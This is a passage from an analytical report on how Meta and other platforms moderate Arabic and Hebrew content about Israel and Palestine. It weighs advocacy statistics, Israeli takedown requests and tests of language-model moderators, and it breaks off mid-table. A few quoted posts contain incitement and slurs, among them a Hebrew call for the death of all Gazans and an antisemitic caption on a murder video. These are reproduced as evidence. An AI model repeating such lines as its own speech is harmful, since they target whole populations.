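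Cristiano's team had a screenshot of the content that Meta had acted on in only 620 of its 3,520 cases. The team could identify the rule involved in 1,144 cases, either because Meta had named it or by inferring it from the context. The rule on dangerous organisations accounted for 654 of these, which is 57% of the cases with an identified rule and 19% of all cases. Its true share of all cases could be much higher or lower than 57%, because the rule is unknown in the other two thirds.

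Among the identified cases, the rule on dangerous organisations came up about eight times as often as the rule on hateful conduct, which accounted for 78 cases. This fits BSR's finding that the dangerous organisations rule places a particular burden on Palestinians. But that rule also carries heavier penalties, and people who lose an account are more likely to seek help than people who lose a comment, so it may be overrepresented in these cases. Suspensions made up a third of all cases and removals of individual posts a quarter, and Cristiano concludes that Meta punished accounts more often than it removed posts. That is true for the people who contacted 7amleh, but may not be true for other users.

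Such a collection can be far from representative. Meta says the word "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other, yet it appears in only 17 of the 3,520 cases. Cristiano notes that complaints involving the word fell after Meta relaxed its ban in 2024, and treats this as confirmation of the earlier problem, but 17 cases are too few to confirm it.

The most reliable numbers come from Meta's replies to appeals from 7amleh, one of its "trusted partners", organisations with a direct channel to the company. Of the 2,828 appeals 7amleh submitted, Meta left nearly half unanswered, but it acknowledged wrongly removing content in 262 cases and wrongly restricting an account in 52. Meta judged these 314 cases by its own rules, so they are not affected by disputes about definitions. They show that Meta made at least 314 errors over five years, but its error rate could still be either very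 low or high.

Of the 262 acknowledged removals, 248 came after October 7, 2023. As a share of appeals, acknowledged removals rose from 0.8% to 23%. Cristiano infers that Meta's moderation became less accurate, which is plausible given the lower thresholds. Meta may also have become more willing to admit mistakes, or 7amleh may have become better at choosing cases to appeal. The figures for restored posts and accounts are less reliable because Cristiano gives a total of 926 restorations in one place, but elsewhere gives 17 before October 7 and 330 after it, which add up to 347.

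Cristiano acknowledges that the study does not measure how likely Meta is to wrongly moderate Palestinian content "relative to other content". Yet the report calls what happened a "structural and intentional erasure" of Palestinians' online presence. The cases are evidence of repeated and sometimes serious errors, but showing intent would require evidence of what people at Meta decided and why. BSR, which interviewed some of them about the events of 2021, found no intentional bias.

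Breakdowns by platform don't show how often each platform makes mistakes, either. Sada Social, another group that documents restrictions on Palestinians, found that 31% of the violations in its 2024 data were on Instagram, 27% on TikTok, 24% on Facebook and 12% on X, according to Global Voices' *Digital erasure* (2025). TikTok's share was more than twice X's, which could be because TikTok makes more mistakes or because more Palestinians use it.

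### Test photos on Instagram

Researchers who create the posts themselves know exactly how many they made. In early 2024 The Markup tested Instagram with 82 new accounts and 14 existing ones. It invented the hashtag #markuptest so that nobody else's posts would appear under it. Twenty accounts posted photographs from the war that showed tanks, soldiers and ruined buildings but no casualties. Other posts showed dogs, food and scenery.

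Within a week, only six of the first 19 war photos had appeared on the hashtag's page, compared with more than 95% of the other posts. In a second round, fewer than a third of the war photos appeared, compared with 92% of the other posts. The Markup calculated that Instagram was 8.5 times as likely to hide a war photo as another post. Instagram did not notify any of the accounts.

This is the only one of these studies with both a known total and a comparison group, so the difference is hard to attribute to who chose to complain. But it relies on about 20 photos and a hashtag page that often worked erratically. Some accounts could see the page while others got no results, and Instagram sometimes deleted whole captions that contained the hashtag. The Markup also measured whether a photo appeared on that page, not whether Instagram removed it.

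The photos were not partisan, and those that The Markup published as a sample came from the Israeli army's press office. If Instagram was hiding pictures of war in general, it was formally treating both sides alike, but the effect would be greatest on people who live among the tanks and ruins. Dooz, a local news outlet in Nablus in the West Bank, told The Markup that it had stopped posting pictures of Israeli tanks, soldiers and checkpoints for fear of losing its audience. It also refers to Hamas as "the Greens" and Gaza as "the region", so people who later search for news of the war in Gaza will not find its reports.

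The Markup found a few complaints from supporters of Israel but no broader evidence that Instagram was suppressing them. Its tests included the hashtags #istandwithisrael and #freepalestine but did not compare Arabic with Hebrew. Meta declined to comment on the war photos. Dani Lever, a Meta spokesperson, said the company was enforcing its rules during a fast-moving conflict in which users were reporting more content. Lever acknowledged errors but said "any implication that we deliberately and systemically suppress a particular voice is false".

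### Violent posts in Hebrew

7amleh also counts violations that platforms miss. It uses the Violence Indicator, a language model trained on posts labelled by its own staff, to find Hebrew posts that attack Palestinians. One post that 7amleh quotes begins "Death to all Gazans, Amen, God willing". It would break Meta's rules on almost any reading, since it wishes death on a whole population.

The totals are much harder to interpret than the example. They come from four publications: the Press Council of South Africa's *Unprecedented surge in hate speech against Palestinians on digital platforms* for early 2023, two by 7amleh for October 2023 and 2024, and Qadi (2026), in *Hashtag Palestine 2025*, for the most recent year.

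| Period | Hebrew posts counted as violent or hateful | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2023 | About 7 million | About 26,000 |
| October 7 to 18, 2023 | 103,000 | About 8,600 |
| 2024 | 12,482,041 | About 34,000 |
| 2025 | 125,947 | About 345 |

The number of posts that 7amleh collected, or the way it counted them, must have changed over time. Its figures imply that Hebrew hate speech fell by two thirds in the days after the October 7 attack and by 99% between 2024 and 2025, and neither drop is believable. The totals are therefore not proof that platforms were failing in 2024 or that they had almost solved the problem in 2025.

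The figure for October 2023 does come with a total. Of the 120,000 posts 7amleh had collected, the Violence Indicator classed 86% as hateful or inciting. That can't be the base rate for Hebrew posts, even in that month. 7amleh must have been collecting posts that were already likely to be hostile, which is a sensible way to find violations but doesn't reliably show how common they are.

Automated counts by monitoring groups also include false alarms, as do those by the platforms they criticise. If a program wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and scans ten million of them, it will report 100,000 violations that don't exist.

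The Violence Indicator counts posts that meet 7amleh's definitions of hateful speech, but the platforms may allow some of those posts, so even an accurate count would not measure moderation errors. Nearly 90% of the posts in 2025 were on X, according to 7amleh's *Hashtag Palestine 2025* (2026), a summary of Qadi's report. X often limits a post's reach instead of removing it, so some posts that are still visible may already have received the penalty that X's rules prescribe. The remaining 13,000 or so posts were on Facebook, so a Hebrew total for both platforms provides very little information about Meta.

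Abukhater (2025), in *Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content During Genocide in Gaza*, also published by 7amleh, draws on stronger material, several thousand hand-checked cases of hate speech and incitement against Palestinians, particularly in Hebrew. 7amleh passed many of them to Meta, which then removed posts. When Meta removes a post after a complaint, it is normally accepting that the post broke its rules and that its own systems had not dealt with it. Abukhater argues that the number and recurrence of such posts show that Meta lacks an effective Hebrew classifier. They show that Meta missed many violations, but a classifier that caught 95% of violations could still miss thousands over a few years. Judging the classifier would also require knowing how many Hebrew posts Meta removed before anyone complained.

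### Antisemitic posts in Arabic

CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism, reports removal rates as well as counts. Its *"Son of a Jew" as a Slur* (2026) collects Arabic posts that used the phrase as an insult, mostly to call someone a traitor or a coward. Many of the targets were not Jewish. One post celebrated the death of Yasser Abu Shabab, who led a militia opposed to Hamas in Gaza, with the words "To hell, you son of a Jew". Another showed an attacker murdering a man in Orthodox Jewish dress, with the caption "We're coming for you, O son of a Jew". Some repeated a line from a 2014 speech by Abu Obaida, a Hamas spokesperson.

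CyberWell reported every post to the platforms and recorded what they did. The table compares the results with CyberWell's 2025 figures for antisemitic content of all kinds, which combine English and Arabic and come from *The State of Online Antisemitism 2025* (2026).

| Platform | "Son of a Jew" posts removed | All antisemitic posts removed, 2025 | Posts that CyberWell reported as breaking platform rules, removed, 2025 |
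|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 80% | 88.8% | 92.6% |
| Meta | 59% | 57.3% | 76.6% |
| YouTube | None found | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| X | 0% | 29.5% | 32.5% |

These rates measure the share of posts CyberWell found and reported that a platform then removed, which is more informative than a bare count. They do not measure recall, because posts that a platform had already removed could not enter the sample. A platform whose software caught nearly everything, leaving only the hardest cases for CyberWell to find, could therefore have a low rate in this table.

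The sample for the slur is also small. CyberWell says only that it had "dozens" of posts across four services. If 30 of them were on Meta's platforms, a removal rate of 59% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, even if CyberWell had picked the posts at random. Meta removed all the posts that called for or justified violence, but these made up only 12% of the sample, perhaps a handful. X removed none of the posts, though it limited the visibility of 15%. Its lack of removals is harder to attribute to chance. If 20 posts were on X and it had been removing 29.5% of such posts, the chance that it would remove none of them is about one in a thousand.

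Removal rates depend heavily on the definition used, as the last column of the table shows. CyberWell uses the working definition of antisemitism adopted by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, and some posts that meet it don't break the platforms' rules. In 2025, Meta removed 57% of all the posts that CyberWell judged antisemitic, but 77% of those that CyberWell considered violations of Meta's rules and escalated. Meta therefore missed or rejected about a quarter of the escalated posts, compared with 43% of the larger group. One of the largest gaps concerns claims that Jews stage attacks on themselves. Platforms removed only 37% of these posts, and CyberWell acknowledges that most platforms have no rule against such claims.

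Who reports a post also affects whether it is removed. YouTube's removal rate for posts reported by CyberWell nearly doubled in 2025, from 17.5% to 34.2%. Late that year, CyberWell became a "priority flagger" and resubmitted all the posts it had reported in 2025 through the new channel. It attributes the rise to its new status and doubts that YouTube's standards changed. Meta and TikTok also treat CyberWell as a trusted partner, according to CyberWell (2026). An ordinary user who reported the same posts might get a much worse response.

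CyberWell's evidence therefore has some of the same limits as 7amleh's. Both groups choose which posts to examine, label them by their own definitions and have better access to Meta than most users. They can show that particular violations stayed up, but not what share of all violations Meta missed. For example, CyberWell found posts with the slur that had been online since 2014, and 7amleh found Hebrew calls for Gazans' deaths. It would be inconsistent to accept one group's examples as proof of a biased system and dismiss the other's as anecdotes.

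### Sampling two languages in the same way

A fair comparison requires the same method in both languages, and these studies come closest to that when comparing Arabic with English. Platforms removed 36% of posts denying the Holocaust in English but only 10% of those in Arabic, according to earlier CyberWell figures published in JNS's *Data show social media companies failing to remove antisemitism*. One organisation collected both sets and looked for the same kind of content, so differing definitions are a less likely explanation for the gap than if two groups had collected them. The Arabic posts may still have been more indirect, or more of them may have been on platforms that remove little.

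If the gap is real, platforms missed more of this content in Arabic than in English, even though BSR found that Meta removed too much in Arabic. Both findings can be true because Meta's software looks for praise of listed organisations in Arabic, and a post can deny the Holocaust without mentioning one.

None of these studies applies one method to Arabic and Hebrew. Human Rights Watch advertised in both languages but received mostly English posts. Magdy and colleagues collected only Arabic. 7amleh has had tools for both languages since it launched an Arabic version of the Violence Indicator in July 2024 (7amleh, 2024), but *Hashtag Palestine 2025* gives a total only for Hebrew. To compare the two languages, 7amleh would have to publish an Arabic total, collect posts in the same way in both languages, count attacks on Israelis and Jews as well as on Palestinians, and have people from both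 communities check the labels.

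## How much of the difference comes from government requests?

Israel's government reports large numbers of posts to social media companies. After October 7, 2023, most of the posts it reported to Meta came from Arab countries, and Meta removed nearly all of them. Part of the gap between Arabic and Hebrew removals therefore comes from these requests, not from differences in classifier accuracy between the two languages. Removals made directly on request are probably a small part of the total, but the requests may also have influenced Meta's software.

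### From a security agency to a platform

In 2015, Israel created a cyber department in its State Attorney's Office. A 2017 law lets the department ask a court to order the removal of some content, such as illegal gambling and terrorist organisations' online activity. No statute lets it seek an order against ordinary users' posts that incite violence. A bill to change this failed in 2018 after Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked for it to be stopped, according to the American legal publication Lawfare. The department instead asks platforms to remove such posts voluntarily.

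Israel's High Court of Justice described the procedure in *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel* (2021). A government body, usually a security agency, sends a post to the department. An examiner checks whether it appears to break Israeli criminal law, and an attorney then checks again. The department may report the post only if it also appears to break the platform's rules, and if the post's severity or reach justifies the harm to free expression. Several platforms treat the department as a "reliable reporter" and review its reports before other people's. The platform makes the final decision, without a court hearing.

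Adalah and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the court to stop these requests. The state replied that the requests were voluntary and that the platforms used their own judgement. It added that most offenders were abroad, beyond the reach of Israeli courts, and that security agencies believed online incitement had influenced much of the wave of stabbings that began in October 2015.

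The court rejected the petition in April 2021, largely because the petitioners had not shown that the platforms failed to decide independently and had not made the platforms parties to the case. But it did not accept that a state's report is like any other user's, since a state deals with the platforms repeatedly and can act against them in other ways. The court also criticised the department for keeping poor records of the posts it wanted removed.

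The department's own figures show how quickly the requests grew:

| Year | Reports | Share removed, in whole or in part |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,241 | 76.5% |
| 2017 | 12,351 | 88% |
| 2018 | 14,283 | 92% |
| 2019 | 19,606 | 90% |

One report can contain hundreds of links, so the number of posts may be much higher than the number of reports. In 2018, 87% of the reports went to Facebook, and about 99% concerned terrorism or incitement to violence. Other platforms also remove most of what Israel reports. During three weeks in spring 2022, Facebook removed about 87% of roughly 3,300 reported items and TikTok about 84% of 770, according to Israel National News.

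Many other governments make such requests. Meta's *Case studies* describes a Saudi request from August 2026 covering 183 accounts and pages, some of which had posted news or political satire. Meta removed 92 under its own rules and hid the other 91 from users in Saudi Arabia. No published figures show whether the Palestinian Authority or the Hamas authorities in Gaza make similar requests.

### Local law or Meta's own rules

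When a government reports a post as illegal, Meta first checks the post against its own rules. If the post breaks them, Meta removes it worldwide, according to Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law*. Otherwise, Meta's lawyers check whether the request is valid and the post is illegal, and staff assess how hiding the post would affect human rights. If the request passes both reviews, Meta hides the post only in the country concerned.

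Whether Meta restricts a post under local law or removes it under its own rules makes a large difference to the person who wrote it. If Meta hides an Egyptian's post only in Israel, nearly all of the post's readers can still see it. A restriction under local law also brings no strike or other penalty, according to Meta's *Locally Illegal Content, Products, or Services*, and Meta usually tells the user which authority requested it. If Meta removes the same post under its rule on dangerous organisations, nobody can see it and the user may receive a severe strike. That user may also never learn that a government was involved, because the more detailed notices described in Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) cover only formal reports that a post violates local law.

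Meta has restricted posts denying the Holocaust under both local law and its own rules. In the second half of 2020, it hid 31 such posts in Israel, where denial is illegal. That October it changed its rules to ban Holocaust denial, and then removed the same 31 posts everywhere.

Meta's public figures cover only restrictions under local law. Meta restricted 22 items in Israel on that basis from July 2023 to June 2025, according to its *Israel*. Because of this limited scope, the low count doesn't establish that Israel rarely makes requests or that Meta rarely agrees to them.

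### The figures leaked in 2025

In April 2025, Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts* gave a very different account, based on internal Meta data from whistleblowers. It reported that Meta had complied with 94% of Israel's takedown requests since October 7, 2023, and had removed more than 90,000 posts as a result. About 95% of the requests fell under Meta's categories for terrorism or for violence and incitement.

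The largest shares of the requests concerned users in Egypt (21.1%), Jordan (16.6%) and the Palestinian territories (15.6%). Arab countries and territories among the top 12 made up about 85% of the total, so most of the posts were probably in Arabic, although the published data are broken down by country, not language. Only 1.3% of Israel's requests concerned users in Israel, whereas 63% of Malaysia's and 95% of Brazil's concerned users in their own countries. Israel's argument to the court about offenders abroad would explain some of this difference, but Israel's requests also influence what people in Egypt can read.

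A compliance rate of 94% does not show whether the removals were right, because it could mean either that the department chooses its cases carefully or that Meta checks them carelessly. Drop Site News found some evidence of carelessness. Every request since October 7 used the same text, whatever the posts contained, and linked to an average of 15 items. The whistleblowers said that people at Meta almost always review government reports, but that Meta had made an exception for Israel and removed posts without human review.

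The data also give an average removal time of 30 seconds. If that is the time from request to removal, people can hardly have been involved. If it is the time a reviewer spent on each post, it is short but long enough to read a caption.

Meta (2025) strongly disagreed with the article, especially its accusations that Meta's staff were biased. "We don't take content down simply because someone tells us to," the company wrote, and said it first checks whether a post breaks its rules. This statement does not specify whether a person or a program makes the check. Meta has also refused some Israeli demands. The Forward reported that Meta would not carry out an Israeli court order against a Facebook page, even by blocking the page only within Israel.

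In *Meta Must End The Systematic Censorship Of Palestinian Content Globally* (2025), 7amleh said the leak confirmed that Israel was running a mass censorship campaign "in direct coordination with Meta". The figures support the claim about scale but are weaker evidence of coordination. Even without coordination, Meta would remove most of the reported posts if most of them broke its rules, which prohibit a great deal of praise for Palestinian armed groups.

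### Posts about the war with Iran

In June 2026, The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* reported that Israel had asked Meta to remove posts during the war that Israel and the United States had begun against Iran that February. Some of the posts mourned Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, supported Iranian missile attacks or showed where missiles had landed. Others expressed outrage at a visit to the Al-Aqsa Mosque compound by Itamar Ben-Gvir, a far-right Israeli minister. Meta removed some of the posts, though the documents do not make clear on what grounds.

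Some of these removals could be correct under Meta's rules. Meta lists Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a dangerous organisation, so a post celebrating their missiles may be a violation. A photograph of a crater is less clearly a violation. According to an unnamed source, Israel had also asked for a general ban on pictures of war damage in its territory, similar to its military censorship of the press, and Meta had so far declined.

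Some requests cited only Meta's rules and did not claim that the posts were illegal in Israel. Under the procedure the state described in court, the department could report a post only if it appeared to be a crime. Its staff may have found an offence without mentioning it, or they may no longer follow that procedure. Israel's Justice Ministry did not respond to The Intercept.

The requests also reused the wording about October 7 that Israel had sent during the war in Gaza. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, took this as a sign that Israeli officials "don't expect their requests are being reviewed very carefully". Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, replied that anyone can report a post and that Meta judges it by the same policies whoever reports it. He called it "wrong and irresponsible" to imply that the requests were unusual or improper.

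### Do the requests train Meta's software?

Removing a post on request could lead to other removals if the post were then used to train a classifier. The whistleblowers told Drop Site News that this happens, even with Israeli requests that no person at Meta has reviewed. Their account is plausible, since Meta says it trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions. But the article includes no training records, and nothing published shows that Israel's requests changed a classifier's scores.

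Training a classifier on posts reported by governments could cause wrongful removals even if every reported post broke the rules. Suppose 1,000 training posts contain a certain prayer, and 200 of them are violations. A classifier that relies on the prayer will give these posts a score near 0.2. A government then reports 300 more posts with the prayer, all of them violations, and the platform adds them to the training data. Now 500 of the 1,300 posts are violations, and the score rises to 0.38. If the threshold is 0.25, the platform would start hiding every post with the prayer, including those by mourners. This happens because a government reports only posts it wants removed. Engineers can correct for this by adding permitted posts that contain the same prayer, or by giving the reported posts less weight.

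A Media Matching Service bank could spread a removal more directly, by deleting new copies of the same image or video. In 2022, London's police asked Meta to review a drill rap track, and Meta removed a video of it from Instagram as a veiled threat. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's automated systems then removed the track more than 100 further times. The Verge Today (2022) reported that the Board eventually ruled that the original video should have stayed up, and that it wanted Meta to require a minimum standard of detail in police requests.

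No published document shows that Meta has added posts reported by Israel to a bank. If it has, it may not know how many it added by mistake. In a separate case in 2022, the Board complained that Meta did not measure the accuracy of its banks for specific policies, according to The Verge Today.

The 2025 leak includes an estimated 38.8 million additional posts that Meta removed or suppressed after expanding its automated moderation in late 2023, about 430 for each post removed on request. Drop Site News presents them as part of an Israeli censorship campaign, but its article does not separate the effect of the requests from that of two other changes. Meta lowered its confidence thresholds in October 2023, and people were posting far more about the conflict. Both changes would have increased automated removals even if Israel had reported nothing.

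### The effect on a comparison of Arabic and Hebrew

In this invented example, people publish 10,000 posts in each language, and 200 in each break the rules. The platform's ordinary moderation works equally well in both languages. A government then reports 60 Arabic posts that are still online, and the platform removes 56 of them.

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed by ordinary moderation | 100 | 100 |
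| Permitted posts removed by ordinary moderation | 20 | 20 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed on request | 46 | 0 |
| Permitted posts removed on request | 10 | 0 |
| All removals | 176 | 120 |
| Precision | 83% | 83% |
| Recall | 73% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0.31% | 0.20% |

The platform removes almost 50% more posts in Arabic than in Hebrew, and a permitted Arabic post is about 50% more likely to be removed than a permitted Hebrew one. An auditor who did not know about the requests might blame the classifier. The requests also led the platform to find 46 real violations that it had missed, which matters to anyone those posts threatened. Even if all 56 removals had been correct, the platform would still have treated speakers of the two languages unequally, because nobody with the same access was reporting violations in Hebrew.

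Direct requests probably have a modest effect. Meta removed more than 90,000 posts after such requests in about 18 months, or roughly 5,000 a month across all countries. Meta does not publish the total number of Arabic posts it removes, but if it were 500,000 a month, requests would account for at most 1% of them, and if it were 50,000, at most 10%. Only about one request in six concerned users in the Palestinian territories, so requests would affect a comparison of Palestinians with Israelis differently from a comparison of all Arabic with all Hebrew posts.

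Requests also cannot directly explain BSR's finding that proactive detection was higher in Arabic in 2021, because that measure leaves out posts that someone had already reported. Israel's earlier requests could have contributed indirectly if Meta had used them to train its Arabic classifiers, but BSR gave other reasons for the gap.

A better estimate would require figures that Meta still does not publish: how many posts Israel reports under Meta's own rules, what languages they are in, how many Meta removes, and how many it later restores. In December 2025, Meta said it was still working out how to record such removals and would try to give a timetable in its regular updates on the Oversight Board's recommendations. In the next update, in March 2026, Meta marked the Board's recommendation to publish figures on government requests as complete, pointed to its reports on requests from EU countries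 and Turkey, and said it would provide no further updates. The UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders wrote to Meta on December 30, 2025, to ask how it handles formal requests and informal pressure from governments, but received no reply.

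## Do language-model moderators treat the two languages more evenly?

A conventional classifier needs thousands of labelled posts in each language, which put Hebrew at a disadvantage on Meta's platforms. A language model can instead apply a written policy to posts in any language it has learned, so it might treat Arabic and Hebrew more evenly. Meta is replacing much of its human review with such models but has published no error rates by language. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside tests, which are mainly in Arabic and use models that may differ from Meta's.

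### From a written policy to a decision

The platform sends the model a prompt that contains the policy, often with definitions and a few sample decisions, followed by the post. The platform can also include the post's picture, the thread or the author's country. The model returns a decision, such as "violates" or "permitted", and usually a short reason.

The invented complaint about missing streetlights on Shaheed M. Street mentions a street named after a man on Meta's list. If the prompt included Meta's newer rule on the word "shaheed", with its three signals of violence, a capable model would recognise the street name, find none of the signals and return "permitted".

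A language model produces text by giving each possible next word a probability. Suppose it gives "violates" a probability of 0.7 and "permitted" 0.3. The platform can compare the 0.7 with a threshold, as it would a classifier's score. If the platform instead lets the model choose at random according to the probabilities, the post will come down in seven runs out of ten on average, and a majority vote over three runs will remove it 78% of the time. A classifier normally gives an identical post the same score every time. Bazaid and Zubiaga ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra three times in each of their tests because the model allowed only this random choice. If a model is less certain in one language, more posts in that language will get middling probabilities, and people who write in it will see less consistent decisions.

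Rules are much easier to change with a language model than with a classifier, because nobody has to relabel old training examples first. Staff can rewrite one paragraph of the prompt, and the new rule applies to every language the same day. But the model may not follow the new rule completely. Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and some of those decisions may have applied rules that Meta has since changed.

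Language models can also use more context if the platform supplies it. A model that receives only a comment made up of Palestinian flags, without the picture or video above it, has no more information than a classifier does. Of 245 mistakes Bazaid and Zubiaga examined, 11 involved comments whose meaning depended on the video or the rest of the thread. Two trained classifiers and GPT-5.6 Terra, with and without sample decisions, all got six of those comments wrong.

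The main drawback of language models is that they need far more computing for each post than small classifiers do. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a comparison of moderation tools in eleven languages, ran its language models on only a sample of the harmless examples in most languages because they were slower. A platform with billions of posts will probably keep small classifiers to pick out suspicious posts, and have a language model check those and the posts that users report.

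That arrangement would close only part of the gap. The hypothetical platform described earlier had 10,000 posts and 200 violations in each language, and its classifier searched for violations only in Arabic. In this version, a language model checks each post the classifier flags before the platform removes it. The model confirms 90% of the flagged violations and clears 80% of the flagged posts that are permitted. Removals after user reports stay the same.

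| | Arabic, classifier alone | Arabic, with a language-model check | Hebrew, no classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 145 | 135 | 45 |
| Permitted posts removed | 65 | 17 | 5 |
| Recall | 72.5% | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| False positive rate | 0.66% | 0.17% | 0.05% |

The check prevents most of the wrongful removals in Arabic, but it doesn't catch the 155 Hebrew violations still online because they never reached the language model. To find those, the platform would have to run the model on Hebrew posts directly or build a better Hebrew classifier.

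### Meta's claims

In a 2025 statement quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Meta wrote that large language models were starting to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models.

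According to the announcement, the systems "can increase capacity in any language based on need". This matters here because Meta was short of Hebrew reviewers when cases surged in May 2021, and a company can rent more computers within hours, faster than it can hire and train reviewers. The announcement's best-known figure, that the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, matters little for comparing Arabic and Hebrew. Meta already had classifiers for both, so both were almost certainly among the 80 or so languages it covered before.

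In Meta's early results, the systems found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught, and cut user reports about impersonation of the celebrities most often targeted by over 80%. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of these results covers incitement, hate speech or praise for banned groups. Whether a post glorifies Hamas is also harder to settle than whether an account belongs to a celebrity, because informed people disagree about it.

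Before deployment, Meta compares each model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". That is a sensible standard if those reviewers know the dialect. But if they misread a Palestinian idiom, the comparison will count a model's correct interpretation as an error.

In November 2026 Meta reported that, on average, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. It had given the same figures in June, but now attributed them to its "latest tests". Suppose human reviewers had removed 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If the percentages apply to those totals, the models would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, and precision would rise modestly, from 90% to 92%.

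Meta employees told The Guardian that the transition was "a mess", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size, and users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Meta replied that everyone was subject to the same rules and could appeal. The complaints, as Harrison Dupré relays them, include no figures for mistakes and do not mention Arabic or Hebrew.

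Both accounts could be accurate, because an average can improve while one language gets worse. In this invented example, reviewers and models judge the same posts:

| | Reviewers' mistakes | Models' mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80 | 100 | +25% |
| Hebrew | 20 | 20 | None |
| Other languages | 900 | 750 | −17% |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

Language models could make fewer errors in Arabic than human reviewers do. In 2020, Facebook's Arabic reviewers misjudged dialects so often that a model might easily have done better. Neither Meta's March announcements nor its integrity report for the first half of 2026 gives an error figure for Arabic or Hebrew.

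Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Such a switch can change decisions in every language at once, even if the policies stay the same. Any test of the Gemini system would be weak evidence of how Muse Spark handles Hebrew. According to heise online, some employees also said Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance, which Meta denied.

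### Similar scores and opposite errors

The November 2026 study by Bazaid and Zubiaga is the most detailed of the recent Arabic tests. It covers sexism rather than incitement, and its comments are in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic rather than Palestinian. But it is useful here because it tested language models and trained classifiers on the same comments and recorded whether each flagged comments that weren't sexist or missed ones that were.

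The two classifiers were trained on about 1,500 labelled comments per dialect. GPT-5.6 Terra and four smaller language models built for Arabic received only the annotators' definition of sexism and, in the main tests, a few labelled examples. GPT-5.6 Terra scored slightly higher than the classifiers on the 1,347 test comments from all three dialects.

| | Two trained classifiers | GPT-5.6 Terra |
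|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.80 |
| Flagged, of comments that all three annotators judged not sexist | 12–14% | 18–23% |
| Missed, of comments that all three judged sexist | 20–22% | 7% |
| False positives as a share of all errors, across test sets | 42–58% | 71–86% |

The second and third rows show false positive and false negative rates for comments on which the annotators agreed. GPT-5.6 Terra missed about a third as much clear sexism as the classifiers but wrongly flagged about 50% more harmless comments. It flagged more than half of the comments that only one of the three annotators considered sexist.

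The model with the higher score would not necessarily be the better moderator. Sexist comments made up 42% of the sample because the researchers deliberately collected many of them. Suppose a platform has 10,000 comments, 200 of them sexist, and all are as clear as the ones on which annotators agreed. A classifier that flags 13% of harmless comments and catches 79% of sexist ones would flag 1,274 harmless comments and catch 158 sexist ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, with rates of 20% and 93%, would flag 1,960 harmless comments and catch 186 sexist ones, which is 686 more harmless comments flagged and 28 more sexist ones caught.

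Many of the mistakes had to do with topic. Of 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and both classifiers got right, 35 were the religious or modesty advice mentioned earlier, 22 were neutral discussion of gender roles, money or law, and 12 attacked one particular woman. The classifiers mostly missed subtler sexism, such as a generalisation about women in the middle of a long story. One person sorted the mistakes into these categories. A moderator that treats a religious topic as a sign of sexism might also treat a prayer for the dead as a sign of support for an armed group, but this study did not test that.

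GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged more comments, including criticism of men, when the researchers replaced the annotators' definition in the policy with one that did not mention women. It still wrongly flagged some comments when given the annotators' definition. This supports the claim that platforms can steer language models with written rules, but also shows that a model may continue to apply a broader standard than the one in its prompt.

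A model's standard can also be closer to some people's views than to others'. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two stricter Moroccan annotators on 83–85% of comments and with the third, more lenient one on 73%. The classifiers' agreement rates varied by no more than three percentage points across the three annotators. If annotators from Haifa and Tel Aviv disagreed about a hostile post, a language model might likewise agree more with one group, and a score against the majority label would not reveal it.

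The models did better with English instructions than with Arabic ones, even though the comments were in Arabic. Across 40 settings (five models, with and without examples, on four test sets), English prompts scored higher in 34, by 0.04 on average. Four of the six exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which did slightly better with Arabic instructions in half of its eight settings. The English advantage came mainly from the smaller models, so a platform using a strong model may not have to worry much about which language it writes its policy in.

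The four Arabic models were much worse moderators overall, with macro-F1 scores of 0.62–0.69, so training a model mainly for Arabic does not in itself make it good at moderating Arabic. They flagged 27–52% of the comments that all three annotators considered harmless. When asked in one test how many of the three annotators would call each comment sexist, the model Fanar gave a number above three for 958 of the 1,347 comments.

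### Safety filters in Arabic

In a second Arabic comparison, Zaghouani tested classifiers and language models on prompts to AI systems rather than social media posts. The best classifier made only 143 mistakes in sorting 4,810 prompts into safe and unsafe, missing 79 unsafe prompts and wrongly flagging 64 safe ones. It reached a macro-F1 of about 0.90 at identifying the type of harm, compared with 0.69 for Fanar and 0.61 for Jais-2, another Arabic language model. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on similar prompts from the same collection. Such scores often fall sharply on new material, as earlier experiments with Hebrew tweets showed.

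Companies also use safety filters, or guard models, which are usually small language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Most of them screen conversations with chatbots, but a platform could use one to screen posts. *SalamahBench* (2026) compares three such filters with human judgements of 1,440 chatbot responses in Arabic:

| Filter | Correct labels |
|---|---|
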